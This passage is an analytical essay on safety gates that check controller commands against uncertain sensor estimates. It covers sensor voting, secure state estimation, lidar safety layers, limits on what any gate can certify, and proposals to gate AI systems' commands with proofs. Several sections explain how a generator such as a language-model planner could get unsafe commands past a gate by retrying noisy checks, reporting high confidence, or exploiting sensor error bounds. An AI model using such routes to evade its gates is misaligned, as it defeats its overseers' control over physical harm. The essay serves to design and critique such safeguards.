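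The proof requires the two good readings to be exactly equal, but readings from real sensors almost never are. If the three sensors report 50.1, 50.0 and 49.9 radians per second, no two agree, so the rule uses sensor 2. It would still use sensor 2 if that sensor reported 20. With ordinary noise, the system therefore relies on sensor 2 alone, without checking it against the others. Taking the median, as the A330 did for most quantities, would be better. But the median is only approximately right, so the attacked and original programs would no longer match exactly, and the controller would need a margin for the error.

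The braking model also shows that a conditional guarantee can be vacuously true. The model allows the car to start at high speed with a wheel that isn't turning, which already violates its own safety condition. The original system is therefore unsafe, so the statement "if it is safe, it stays safe under attack" is true regardless of the sensors. The argument about the voting rule would still be useful in a corrected model.

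Xiang and colleagues later replaced the yes-or-no question with a measure of how much safety an attack removes, for attacks that shift a reading by a limited amount. In their example, a car at 100 km/h must be able to stop for an obstacle 40 m away, and starts braking at 60 m. An attacker who can shift the reading by 10 m halves the spare distance, from 20 m to 10 m. The measure suits real sensors better, but it again depends on a bound on the shift.

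### The 737 MAX with two vanes

Xiang and colleagues also model the 737 MAX, whose automatic trim system, MCAS, originally used one angle-of-attack vane per flight. Their model covers only the path from the vanes to MCAS. They leave the aircraft's dynamics and MCAS itself undefined, since proving an airliner safe is beyond current methods. According to the paper, comparing the two vanes' readings and passing on an angle of 0 if they differ restores robust safety.

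The printed proof has a gap. The original model already lets either vane, but not both, return any value. Under the paper's definition, an attack on the left vane makes its value arbitrary in every case, including when the right vane's value is already arbitrary. Both vanes can then report the same false angle, which cannot happen in the original model, so the two versions are not equivalent.

If at least one vane is exact, two equal readings must both be correct, so MCAS receives either the true angle or 0. But a single faulty vane can still switch MCAS off, so the aircraft has to be safe without it, which is an assumption of the model and isn't proved. Comparing readings from real vanes also requires a tolerance, and two vanes frozen at the same wrong angle would violate the assumption that at least one is exact.

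### How many sensors are enough?

For linear systems, control theorists know exactly how much redundancy is needed to recover the true state. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time, together with the known commands, determine its state. A distance sensor alone makes the car observable, since the change in distance gives the speed, but a speed sensor alone does not, because the car can travel at 20 m/s at any distance from an obstacle.

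When up to s sensors may return arbitrary values and the others are free of noise, software can recover the exact state if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed (*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, 2015).

For example, suppose a car has two distance sensors and one speed sensor, at most one of which is corrupted. The distance sensors read 37 m and 34 m, both readings fall by 20 m every second, and the speed sensor reads 20 m/s. Either the obstacle is 37 m away and the second distance sensor is wrong, or it is 34 m away and the first is wrong. Each explanation needs only one corrupted sensor, so the data cannot distinguish them. The condition fails here because removing both distance sensors leaves only the speed, which does not determine the distance. More speed sensors would not help, but a third distance sensor would.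 If it also read 34 m, a true distance of 37 m would require two corrupted sensors, which the assumption excludes.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose two different states could each explain the readings with at most s corrupted sensors. Together, the two explanations assume that at most 2s sensors are corrupted, so all the others must be correct under both. If those others can distinguish any two states, only one explanation can fit. Otherwise, an attacker can corrupt s sensors so that the readings fit a false state equally well. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends this argument to systems where r actuators may also be corrupted. The remaining sensors must then determine the state even when any 2r of the commands are unknown.

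Therefore, no method can always recover the state once half or more of the sensors are corrupted, as *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) notes. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) shows that recovering the state is equivalent to error correction, in which a receiver reconstructs a message although some of its symbols are wrong. Detecting corruption takes less redundancy, because the system only has to stay observable after the removal of any s sensors. For example, two vanes are enough to detect one fault, but correcting it takes three.

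Finding the corrupted sensors can take a lot of computation. *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (2020) describes the simplest method, an exhaustive search, which tries possible sets of corrupted sensors until the remaining readings fit a single state. If five of 20 sensors are corrupted, there are 15,504 possible sets. Noisy readings never fit any state exactly, so the software has to accept small discrepancies and can miss a corrupted sensor whose readings are only slightly off.

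The most important assumption is the value of s, the number of corrupted sensors, and it cannot be proved. A single cause can corrupt several sensors. If the same cold air can freeze two vanes, s has to be 2, and the aircraft needs five vanes. If one transmitter can spoof every satellite receiver on board, no number of receivers is enough. Redundant sensors also often share a bus, a clock and the software that compares them. A fault in any of these can affect every reading, and the comparison software joins the trusted base.

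### A simple sensing path for the gate

Designers can give the gate its own perception method, simple enough to analyse, instead of adding sensors. Bansal, Kim and colleagues, including Lui Sha of the Simplex architecture, do this for self-driving cars in *Perception Simplex* (2022). They looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports and found that in each, the automation had failed to detect, or had ignored, an obstacle in the car's path: a truck, a white trailer, a crash barrier and a pedestrian.

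In one design, the normal driving software interprets the scene with neural networks, while a separate safety layer uses a laser scanner (lidar) and a conventional geometric algorithm. The safety layer applies the brakes if it finds an obstacle that the car could hit and the driving software has missed.

The safety layer can be simple because avoiding a collision requires little information. The layer only has to locate the line on the road that the car must not cross, without overestimating the distance to it by more than a fixed limit. It doesn't have to distinguish a truck from a wall.

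The lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams. On a flat road, the line between the points where two neighbouring beams land is level. If the upper beam hits an obstacle instead, the line rises steeply, and the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle if the angle changes by more than 10°. Bansal and colleagues prove which upright obstacles this step detects: those hit by two beams, or by one beam at a point high enough above the last point on the road. For the lidar on the cars that recorded Waymo's public driving data, the minimum detectable height is below 0.5 m everywhere within its 75 m range.

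The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The safety layer also groups points into objects and filters out noise, and a filter that discards a few stray points could also discard a small obstacle.

A second theorem turns the detection range into a speed limit. If a is the braking rate, L the longest computing delay and D the distance available for stopping, the car can stop for any stationary obstacle of the required height if its speed stays below

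√((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the paper's simulation, this gives a speed limit of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 m, but beyond about 21 m its 32 beams are too far apart for the proof to guarantee that they will detect the back of a sedan.

### Detection results and uncovered obstacles

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data:

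| Obstacles, counted separately in every frame | Number |
|---|---|
| All labelled obstacles | 98,224 |
| Far enough away for the theorem to apply | 93,030 |
| Of these, at risk of a collision with the car | 7,565 |
| Detected according to the automatic evaluation | 7,402 |
| Apparently missed, then inspected by hand | 163 |

The inspection found no real misses. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. This is a good result, but the count makes it look stronger than it is, because the same vehicle appears in frame after frame. All ten split detections, for example, were of the same vehicle.

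In 2,400 simulated runs, a car drove toward a stopped vehicle. When the vehicle was hidden from the driving software, the safety layer did as well as braking from the first moment at speeds below the limit, but it had more collisions at speeds above it.

Several kinds of obstacle and condition remain outside the guarantee:

- **Near obstacles:** At least one beam must land on the road in front of the obstacle. The roof lidar on the Waymo cars cannot do this for obstacles closer than 6.7 m, though extra lidars mounted lower down could help.
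- **Low or narrow obstacles:** An obstacle 75 m away must be about 17 cm wide. Regulators would have to set the minimum height that cars must detect.
- **Approaching obstacles:** The theorem covers obstacles that stand still or move away, but not a pedestrian who steps into the road.
- **Obstacles that return no usable signal:** Very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can defeat the laser, and so can smoke and fog.
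- **Attacks:** Someone may deceive the lidar with false laser signals.

The theorem applies only between the minimum distance and the lidar's maximum range, and bad weather shortens that range. According to the paper's rule of thumb, haze reduces it by a factor of ten and dense fog by a factor of a hundred. In haze, the range falls from 75 m to 7.5 m, which leaves a strip 0.8 m deep where the theorem applies. A car moving at 10 m/s crosses this strip in 0.08 seconds, less time than a typical lidar needs for one rotation. In dense fog, the range is shorter than the minimum distance, so the theorem doesn't apply at any distance.

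The safety layer removes the neural network from the trusted computing base for the obstacles that the theorem covers. The lidar, its driver, the unverified parts of the algorithm and the brakes must still be trusted. So must the bus and the clock, because the paper assumes that all data arrive on time and without loss. For every other obstacle, safety depends on the safety layer and the driving software not both missing it at the same moment. Fog makes such a joint failure more likely because it blinds cameras as well as lidar.

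### Trust in a count or in independence

Voting and secure state estimation replace trust in each sensor with trust in a limit on how many sensors can be wrong at once. A separate sensing path relies on an assumption its theorem doesn't cover, that the path is independent of the main one. Engineers have to justify either assumption outside the proof, and small mistakes in it matter a great deal. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong on a given flight. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 3 in 100 million. If just 1% of these failures have a cause that affects all three sensors, the chance rises to about 1 in a million, more than 30 times as high. Two more sensors of the same type would hardly lower it, because the shared cause would affect them too. A sensor that works on a different physical principle could help more,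 but only if it doesn't share a power supply, bus or software with the others.

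## What can a gate guarantee when it cannot see the true state?

Redundant sensors, simple sensing paths and tested error bounds all make a gate less likely to use a wrong state estimate, but none of them rules this out. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* proves what a gate must certify for its guarantee to hold with any controller, and then proves a limit on how well any gate with the same sensors can perform.

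### A gate that lists the permitted commands

In the paper's setting, a generator proposes commands, which can reach the actuator only through a gate. The generator can be any program, such as a planner, a neural network or a language model. Before each decision, the gate computes a set of permitted commands from the sensor readings. If the proposed command is in this set, the actuator carries it out. If not, a separately certified fallback takes over.

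A command counts as safe in a state if carrying it out there breaks no safety rule and leaves the fallback able to take over. The car from the earlier examples is travelling at 20 m/s. If the obstacle is 37 m away, every command from full braking to full acceleration is safe for the next 0.1 seconds. If it is 34 m away, only braking at 4 m/s² or harder is safe. A gate that estimates the distance as 37 m when it is really 34 m therefore permits many unsafe commands.

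Theorem 1 concerns the worst generator that could sit behind such a gate. The highest probability with which any generator can get an unsafe command executed equals the probability that the permitted set contains at least one unsafe command. The proof has two halves:

- An unsafe proposal reaches the actuator only if it is in the permitted set, so the probability cannot be higher.
- A generator that knows the true state can pick out an unsafe command whenever the set contains one, so the probability can be that high.

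Suppose the gate always permits ten commands, and 5% of the time one of them is unsafe. A generator that picks at random sends an unsafe command 0.5% of the time. After an update, the generator might always pick the unsafe command when there is one, and the rate would rise to 5% even though the gate had not changed. 5% is the lowest bound that holds for every generator, so a guarantee is independent of the generator exactly when it covers the whole permitted set.

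Assuming that the generator knows the true state when the gate does not is pessimistic, but it covers planners that retry, retrained planners, and planners that have learned where the gate is weak. The risk with one particular planner may be much lower, though engineers would have to measure it again after every update.

Here, a command is "unsafe" if it has no certificate, though some such commands would do no harm. The theorem therefore shows that a sound permitted set is necessary for limiting how often uncertified commands get through, whatever the generator, but not that one is necessary for avoiding accidents.

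### Why testing commands one at a time fails

In the retry problem mentioned earlier, the gate certifies each test when it should certify the whole series of attempts. Each test meets its intended 5% error limit, but the planner needs only one reading that passes by chance, so the error rate grows to 40% over ten attempts and 92% over fifty.

These figures assume independent errors. If no two tests ever failed together, ten attempts would succeed 50% of the time and twenty would always succeed. If all the tests shared the same error, the rate would stay at 5% however many attempts were made. Designers who don't know which case applies can divide the 5% among the attempts, but that leaves only 0.1% per test for fifty attempts, and nothing if the planner can retry without limit.

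A gate avoids the problem if it permits a command only when the command is safe in every state in the uncertainty set U(x̂). As long as the true state is in that set, every command the gate permits is safe, however many proposals a planner submits. With a distance reading of 37 m and a 3 m error bound, for example, the gate rejects the planner's thousandth request to accelerate just as it rejected the first.

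The gate can safely narrow the permitted set to the generator's suggested commands, because removing commands adds no risk. But if the gate skips its check whenever the generator reports high confidence, any generator can bypass the check by reporting high confidence.

### A risk budget for a whole run

An accident during a run requires at least one of three failures:

- The true state leaves the uncertainty set at some moment. The probability of this over the whole run is Γ.
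- At step t, the gate permits a command that is not safe in every state in the set. The probability of this is εₜ.
- The design-time certificate fails, for example because a rare disturbance exceeds what the fallback's proof covers. The probability of this is η.

If none of these happens, every proposal that the actuator carries out is safe in the true state, and the fallback takes over only where it can cope. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

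probability of an accident ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

The sum is valid even if the failures are related. It has no term for the generator, so engineers can replace the generator mid-run without changing the bound. A poor generator makes the system less useful, because the gate rejects more of its proposals and the fallback takes over more often.

The middle term can become large. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, an hour contains 36,000 decisions, so a gate that judges commands by running random simulations and errs once in a million decisions adds 3.6% to the hourly risk. A deterministic gate might instead subtract 3 m from the reading and evaluate the inequality, with a proof that any command that passes is safe for every state in the uncertainty set. Every εₜ is then zero, and the bound shrinks to Γ + η. The paper recommends this design, in which only the state estimate involves statistics. The budget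 does not include programming errors in the gate, because the calculation assumes that the code does what the designers proved. VeriPhy's chain of proofs addresses that separate problem.

Most of the remaining doubt is about Γ, which has every weakness of the error bound it is based on. Γ must also hold for every generator, and a bound calibrated with one controller does not ensure that.

Classical Simplex is a special case of this budget, with one proposal per cycle, a deterministic switching rule and an uncertainty set containing only the point x̂. If x̂ is always exact, Γ is zero and the bound is η. A real distance sensor is almost never exact, so Γ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. The plant may still be safe, for instance because its designers left generous margins elsewhere, but this theorem no longer proves it.

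The theorem covers a single gate. If one gate controls the steering and another controls the brakes, the safety of a steering command can depend on what the brake gate permits, so engineers would have to redo the calculation.

### A limit that no gate can beat

The budget is useful only if some gate can keep its risk low and still permit useful commands. The paper's Theorem 2 shows when this is impossible. Let x be the state with the obstacle 37 m away and x′ the state with the obstacle 34 m away, both at 20 m/s. Accelerating is safe in x and unsafe in x′. Three numbers describe the gate and its readings:

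- **α** is the probability, in state x′, that the permitted set contains an unsafe command.
- **β** is the probability, in state x, that the gate refuses to let the car accelerate.
- **δ** measures how different the two states look to the gate. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of anything the gate could observe. It is 0 if the readings follow the same pattern in both states and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart. Statisticians call it the total-variation distance.

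The theorem states that α + β + δ ≥ 1. Its proof takes three steps:

1. In x′, permitting acceleration is an error, so the gate does it with probability at most α.
2. The gate's decision depends only on what it observes and on any random numbers it draws. Its probability of permitting acceleration therefore differs by at most δ between the two states, and in x it is at most α + δ.
3. In x, the gate permits acceleration with probability 1 − β. So 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which is the theorem.

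Suppose a useful command is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and the two states produce nearly the same readings (δ = 0.1). If the gate may allow the command at most 1% of the time in the unsafe state, then β, the rate at which it refuses the command in the safe state, is at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.1 = 0.89, or 89%.

The proof makes no assumptions about how the gate works and does not require the readings to follow a bell curve. A gate with a faster computer or a better neural network has the same limit if it receives the same readings.

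For readings that do follow a bell curve, statisticians know exactly how well the best possible gate can do. Wan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, a companion paper, use this result to work out when sensors are good enough for a gate. Applied to the car, with one distance reading, an exact speed and α = 1%, it gives these figures:

| Standard deviation of the distance error | δ | Minimum refusals under Theorem 2 | Refusals by the best possible gate |
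|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0.10 | 89% | 98% |
| 3 m | 0.38 | 61% | 91% |
| 1 m | 0.87 | 12% | 25% |
| 0.5 m | 0.997 | 0% | 0.01% |

Theorem 2's generality therefore makes it optimistic for ordinary sensor noise. If both error rates may be as high as 5%, Wan and colleagues' exact rule requires the two distances to differ by at least 3.29 standard deviations. For a difference of 3 m, the sensor's standard deviation must be 0.91 m or less.

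More readings help if their errors are independent. The average of nine readings from the 3 m sensor is as good as one reading from the 1 m sensor. But at one reading per control cycle, the car travels 16 m between the first reading and the ninth. Averaging also does not remove an offset that is the same in every reading.

### Telling two states apart is not enough

A gate can need more information than Theorem 2 suggests, because it has to rule out every unsafe state, not just one. Suppose a robot approaches a wall that runs diagonally across the map. It has a precise sensor for its east–west position but none for its north–south position. The east–west reading would usually be enough to distinguish two particular points, one nearer the wall than the other. But the robot could be anywhere along a north–south line that crosses the wall, so the gate cannot certify a move toward the wall, however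 precise the sensor becomes.

Wan and colleagues prove that this gap is typical whenever the sensors leave some direction unmeasured. In their example, a designer has to divide a fixed number of measurements between two directions. Putting all of them into one direction is the best way to tell two given points apart, but the gate can then never certify the command. The best split for certification is 63% to 37%. Testing that sensors can distinguish a clear road from one particular obstacle therefore does not show that a gate could rely on them.

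### False readings that fit together

The limit is strictest when δ = 0. This happens with the constant 3 m offset described earlier, which makes an obstacle 34 m away look exactly like one at 37 m. The theorem then gives α + β ≥ 1, so a gate that never approves an unsafe action has to refuse every time.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied this situation for deliberate attacks on systems described by linear equations, such as simple models of power grids and water networks. They found that an attack is undetectable exactly when some normal operating condition would produce the same readings. A monitor that raised an alarm during such an attack would also raise one in that normal condition.

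A consistency check can't detect false readings that agree with each other and with the model, and adding more checks of this kind doesn't help.

Pasqualetti and colleagues compared static, dynamic and active monitors. A static monitor uses the readings from one moment at a time, so it misses any attack that disturbs only the plant's motion. A dynamic monitor also uses the plant's equations, which makes deception much harder because the false readings have to obey the physics at every instant. An active monitor adds small test signals to the commands and checks for the plant's response. This exposes an attacker who replays old recordings, since they lack that response. In the worst case, however, the active monitor detects no more than the dynamic one. In a linear system, the response to the test signal is just added to the readings, so an attack that produces the same readings as a normal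 condition without the signal still does so with it. Sensor noise doesn't make undetectable attacks detectable either, and may conceal additional ones.

These results assume a worst-case attacker who knows the whole system. Most faults and many attackers are less capable, so monitors are still worth having. But the absence of an alarm is weak evidence against errors that the monitor could not have detected. The argument behind Theorem 2 implies that a monitor that raises false alarms in at most 1% of normal runs detects false readings in at most 1% of runs when δ = 0, and in at most 11% when δ = 0.1.

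When a false state would produce the same measurements as the true one, a gate can tell them apart only with a measurement that differs between the two. A train's balise provides one, and the intact sensors may too if an attacker or fault can alter only a few sensors.

### The same conflict in supervisory control

Researchers in supervisory control, another branch of control theory, found the underlying conflict in the 1980s. Supervisory control deals with systems that move from one event to the next, such as a production line. A supervisor watches some of the events and decides which events to allow.

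Suppose a storage slot has room for one part, and a robot may insert a part only when the slot is empty. A chute sometimes drops a part into the slot, and no sensor registers this, so the supervisor cannot tell whether a part has dropped. To allow insertion exactly when the slot is empty, the supervisor would have to both allow and forbid the same event after the same observations, as Schmidt explains in *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*.

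Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, worked out when a supervisor can succeed with such partial information. They call a specification without this conflict "observable", which is not the sense used in the discussion of redundant sensors. Apart from a technical condition, a supervisor that enforces a specification exactly exists if and only if the specification is observable and events that the supervisor cannot prevent never violate it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* does not present this idea as new. In the older theory, two histories look either the same or different, while Theorem 2 also covers states that are merely hard to tell apart.

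Later work allows for falsified observations. *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks* (Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha, 2017) gives the example of an intruder who must complete several steps to obtain someone's login details. Each step has its own log, and one log may be false. With two logs, an entry in only one of them could mean either that the user is honest and the entry is false, or that the user is an intruder and the other log has lost its entry. Three logs are enough to distinguish these cases, because an intruder who has completed all the steps will have entries in at least two logs, while an honest user will have an entry in at most one.

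The general test excludes, for each pair of possible attackers, every observation that either could have altered, then checks whether the remaining observations still leave a conflict. The 2s rule for redundant sensors uses the same doubling.

*CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Zheng, Shu and Lin, 2026) considers attacks that alter both observations and commands. Its supervisor allows an event only if the event is safe in every state compatible with what the supervisor has observed, the same rule the gate applies to the uncertainty set. The paper's algorithm checks in advance whether this supervisor can enforce a given specification, but for a model with n states its worst-case running time grows with 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a number with more than 300 digits when n is 10.

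### Three ways to live with the ambiguity

Theorem 2 means that the gate cannot resolve the ambiguity through a better decision rule. It does not mean that a system with poor sensors has to be dangerous, and the paper lists three alternatives that involve no extra risk.

Designers can exclude the dangerous state in advance. The conflict between 34 m and 37 m arises at 20 m/s. If the designers limit the car to 19 m/s, accelerating for one cycle is safe at either distance, so the gate no longer needs to distinguish between them. The car then drives more slowly even when the road is clear, and the guarantee depends on the car staying within that limit.

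When the sensor data fit two possible states, the gate can permit only commands that are safe in both. At 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² or harder is safe whether the obstacle is 34 m or 37 m away. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, built a safety filter on this principle. They simulated a vehicle that had to stay inside a square and below a maximum speed. It had two sensors for each position coordinate and two for each velocity component, and three of the eight gave false readings. Four states fit the data, and the software could not determine which was true. The filter chose commands that were safe for all four, and the vehicle stayed within its limits.

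The guarantee of Tan and colleagues holds only while such a common command exists. In their example with one false sensor, they can guarantee in advance that the vehicle will respect a speed limit, but they cannot do the same for a position limit. Speed can be calculated from changes in position, but speed readings alone do not determine position, so they cannot settle which of two conflicting position sensors is right. The filter also relies on the exhaustive search described earlier, which covers 56 combinations of sensors in this simulation. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) studies how to find a safe command with less computation.

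If no command is safe in every possible state, the gate has to switch to the fallback. This works only if the gate has ensured, in every earlier cycle, that the fallback remained usable from every state in the uncertainty set.

A fourth choice, for a designer who may accept some risk, is to permit the command and count the probability of an accident against an agreed limit. Theorem 2 then gives the minimum risk that a given amount of usefulness requires.

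### When the fallback needs the same state

The paper treats the fallback as an already certified recovery mode and includes its remaining risk in η. This is reasonable for full braking, which needs no distance reading. But if the fallback relies on the same estimate as the gate, as the delivery robot's did, one bad estimate can make both fail, so the fallback's certificate has to cover estimation errors too.

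The limit in Theorem 2 also applies to a fallback that has to choose between manoeuvres, and a fallback cannot refuse to act. In the earlier example of an aircraft approaching a mast, only a left turn is safe if the true course passes 35 m to the left, and only a right turn is safe if it passes 15 m to the right. By the same argument as before, the probabilities of turning the wrong way in the two cases add up to at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 the sum is at least 90%, so in one of the cases the fallback turns the wrong way at least 45% of the time. No certificate for this fallback could give a small η if both courses are still possible when it takes over.

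A ground vehicle can usually stop to avoid danger, although stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing has its own dangers. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its designers have to make sure that some manoeuvre remains safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. Separate sensors for the fallback, an earlier takeover or a cruising height above all terrain can help. But the aircraft has to land before its fuel runs out, and it needs an accurate position to do so.

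## What would a certificate for an AI system's command have to state about its sensors?

Some AI safety researchers want to put gates between advanced AI systems and any machine that could cause serious harm. An AI system would have to supply a proof that its command is safe, and the hardware would not act without one. These proposals cover drones, laboratories and power grids as well as vehicles, and in every case the proof needs a correct estimate of the physical state.

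### Hardware that demands a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose "provable contracts", which are secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal specification before the action can happen. The hardware might check a proof, a cryptographic signature or both. One of their examples is an aircraft that blocks attempts to fly it into buildings.

The proposal relies on proofs that can be very hard to find but easy to check. One proof checker for the formal language Metamath is only 300 lines of Python. People therefore don't have to trust the AI system that found the proof, or even understand the proof, as long as they trust the checker and the specification.

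The aircraft can avoid buildings only if its position estimate is accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro list how to ensure this among their open research problems. They note that someone could hack a single camera and alter its video, so they suggest comparing several sensors. Ultimately they want signatures and proofs to attest to the physical state with very high confidence, but they don't explain how to achieve this.

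To counter tampering, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a device could contain sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, and erase its cryptographic keys if these detect an intrusion. A distance sensor without its key could no longer sign readings, so a gate that requires signatures would reject them. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that attackers could exploit this to disable equipment. Anyone who could trigger a car's tamper sensors could force it to brake.

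Tamper detection protects the device but not the signals that reach it. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest computer chips that check their location with a secure GPS module and run only in permitted places. Counterfeit satellite signals, like those behind the false terrain warnings, would enter through the module's antenna without anyone touching the hardware. The module could process them correctly and still place the chip in the wrong country.

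### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

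For the car, the world model would contain the equations of motion and the assumed sensor errors, and the specification would be d > 0.

Dalrymple and colleagues write in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics is not enough, because safety also depends on initial conditions, which people have to infer from observations with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. In another footnote, they calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A false state estimate is one way for the model to be wrong.

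The paper also proposes monitors that check during operation for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trustworthy backup system. For a self-driving car, the backup would have a smaller specification and its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that verified sensors may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not. They rank world models by how much safety they would provide, and suggest that designers may want the highest level for sensors. That level uses no world model and requires a claim to hold in every possible world. A claim that a sensor's software never changes a number before signing it might meet this standard, but a claim about the sensor's accuracy cannot, because in some possible worlds there is fog or a glass panel in front of it.

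### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple was also the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) planned an AI "gatekeeper" that would let another AI system act only within proven limits. The guarantee was to hold for every member of an infinite family of plausible initial conditions. As with checking every state in the uncertainty set, someone would have to justify that the family includes the real initial condition. Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the models because the certification would depend on them.

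ARIA (2025) has since reconsidered the planned machine-learning phase because the programme's leaders expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, confirmed in a new version of *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

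ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page now lists eight new projects, worth £22 million, on proofs for software and hardware. ARIA cancelled a planned call for applications that involve physical systems, although existing projects of that kind will run to completion. Proofs about software alone largely avoid the sensor problem, because a program can read its own memory exactly. Ammann plans to return to physical systems such as transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

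Ammann observes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit these carefully. A sensor's error bound is one such assumption. Ammann also lists as an open problem how to give anyone who receives a proof good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them "and not some other system". For example, a proof about the car's original distance sensor does not cover a cheaper replacement that a garage has since fitted.

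### The dispute about measurement

Critics of these proposals accept that people can prove things about programs, but doubt that such proofs can guarantee what happens in the world. A proof about a physical system needs data about the system's initial state, which a better theorem prover would not supply. Collecting this data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. Two numbers are enough for the car, but to prove that a new molecule cannot harm anyone, researchers would need a detailed description of the human body. In 2024, scientists at Google completed a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct errors in it by hand.

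Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so poor knowledge leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. They add that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world. A world model at least makes these beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

Proponents can also choose safety conditions that require little measurement. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that a safety authority has not signed. The machine would only have to check a signature, not predict whether the sequence causes disease. The authority would still have to make that prediction, but it could spend weeks on it and consult experts.

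Signed permission works for the DNA machine because its orders arrive as data. No authority can sign the distance to an obstacle in advance, so the car has to measure it, and its guarantee holds only if the stated uncertainty is large enough to cover the measurement error. The critics make a strong point that engineers usually derive error bounds from ordinary use, while an attacker, or a capable planner that gains from the sensor's mistakes, may look for the rare situations in which the bounds fail.

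### A certificate for the car

Suppose an AI planner commands the car from the earlier examples to accelerate for 0.1 seconds. The distance sensor reads 43 m and the speed sensor reads 20 m/s. The car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s², and the obstacle is stationary. Besides this model and the condition d > 0, the certificate would need the following entries, whose test results are invented for illustration.

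| Field | Entry for the car | What a checker can verify | What it must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Distance sensor 43 m, speed sensor 20 m/s, with serial numbers | Both signatures are valid and both sensors are on the approved list | The sensors are on this car, correctly mounted and pointing at the obstacle |
| Error bound and evidence | ±3 m and ±0.5 m/s; no larger error in 3 million independent tests of each sensor, on dry roads in daylight | The laboratory's signature and the statistics | The laboratory did the tests, and today's conditions are similar |
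| Uncertainty set | 40 to 46 m, 19.5 to 20.5 m/s | The set follows from the readings and bounds | The true state was in the set at the time of measurement |
| Time and expiry | Acceleration must start within 0.08 s of the measurement | The calculation of the 0.08 s, and the age of the reading by the gate's clock | The time stamps and the clock are right |
| Probability of error | At most 2 in a million per decision | The sum of the two sensors' error rates | The error rates themselves |
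| Fallback | Full braking when the 0.1 s are over, unless a new certificate arrives | Braking at 6 m/s² is enough from every state that the car could have reached | The brakes achieve 6 m/s² on this road |

The expiry time follows from the acceleration test in the first example. That test allowed for one cycle of acceleration, but the car also moves between the measurement and the start of the command. The certificate therefore has to cover up to 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.18 seconds. In the worst case, the obstacle is 40 m away at the time of measurement, and the car is doing 20.5 m/s and accelerating the whole time:

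12 × 40 = 480 > 20.5² + 8 × (2 × 0.18² + 2 × 20.5 × 0.18) ≈ 479.8

The command passes, and the car would stop less than 2 cm from the obstacle if it then braked fully. If the acceleration started 0.01 seconds later, the right-hand side would be about 483 and the command would fail.

The designers can prove once that a command is safe whenever the numbers satisfy the inequality, since rechecking a complete proof every 0.1 seconds would be far too slow. Each certificate then cites this theorem and includes the numbers and signatures.

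If the gate's clock made a reading look 0.15 seconds newer than it was, the gate could accept a command that leads to a collision at about 7 m/s, even though both sensors were within their bounds.

The error bound needs its own expiry date, because sensors age and garages replace parts. It should also lapse when conditions no longer resemble those in the tests, for instance in fog. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar rule for whole AI systems, which would run for a limited period and then shut down or enter a safe mode unless someone re-verifies them.

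The certificate must state the period its error probability covers, since a probability of two in a million per decision can add up to 7.2% per hour. A guarantee of at most one in 100,000 per hour would require each sensor's error to exceed its bound no more than about once in 7 billion readings. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 22 billion independent readings per sensor with no error above the bound.

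Full braking needs no distance reading, but the car has to detect when it has stopped, and locked wheels can be mistaken for a standstill. The certificate should therefore name the sensor that detects a standstill or require the brakes to stay on until a person releases them.

### What a signature proves

A sensor that signs its readings uses a secret key to compute a signature from each message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. As long as the secret key has stayed secret, a valid signature shows that the message came from the device with that key and that nobody changed it on its way to the gate.

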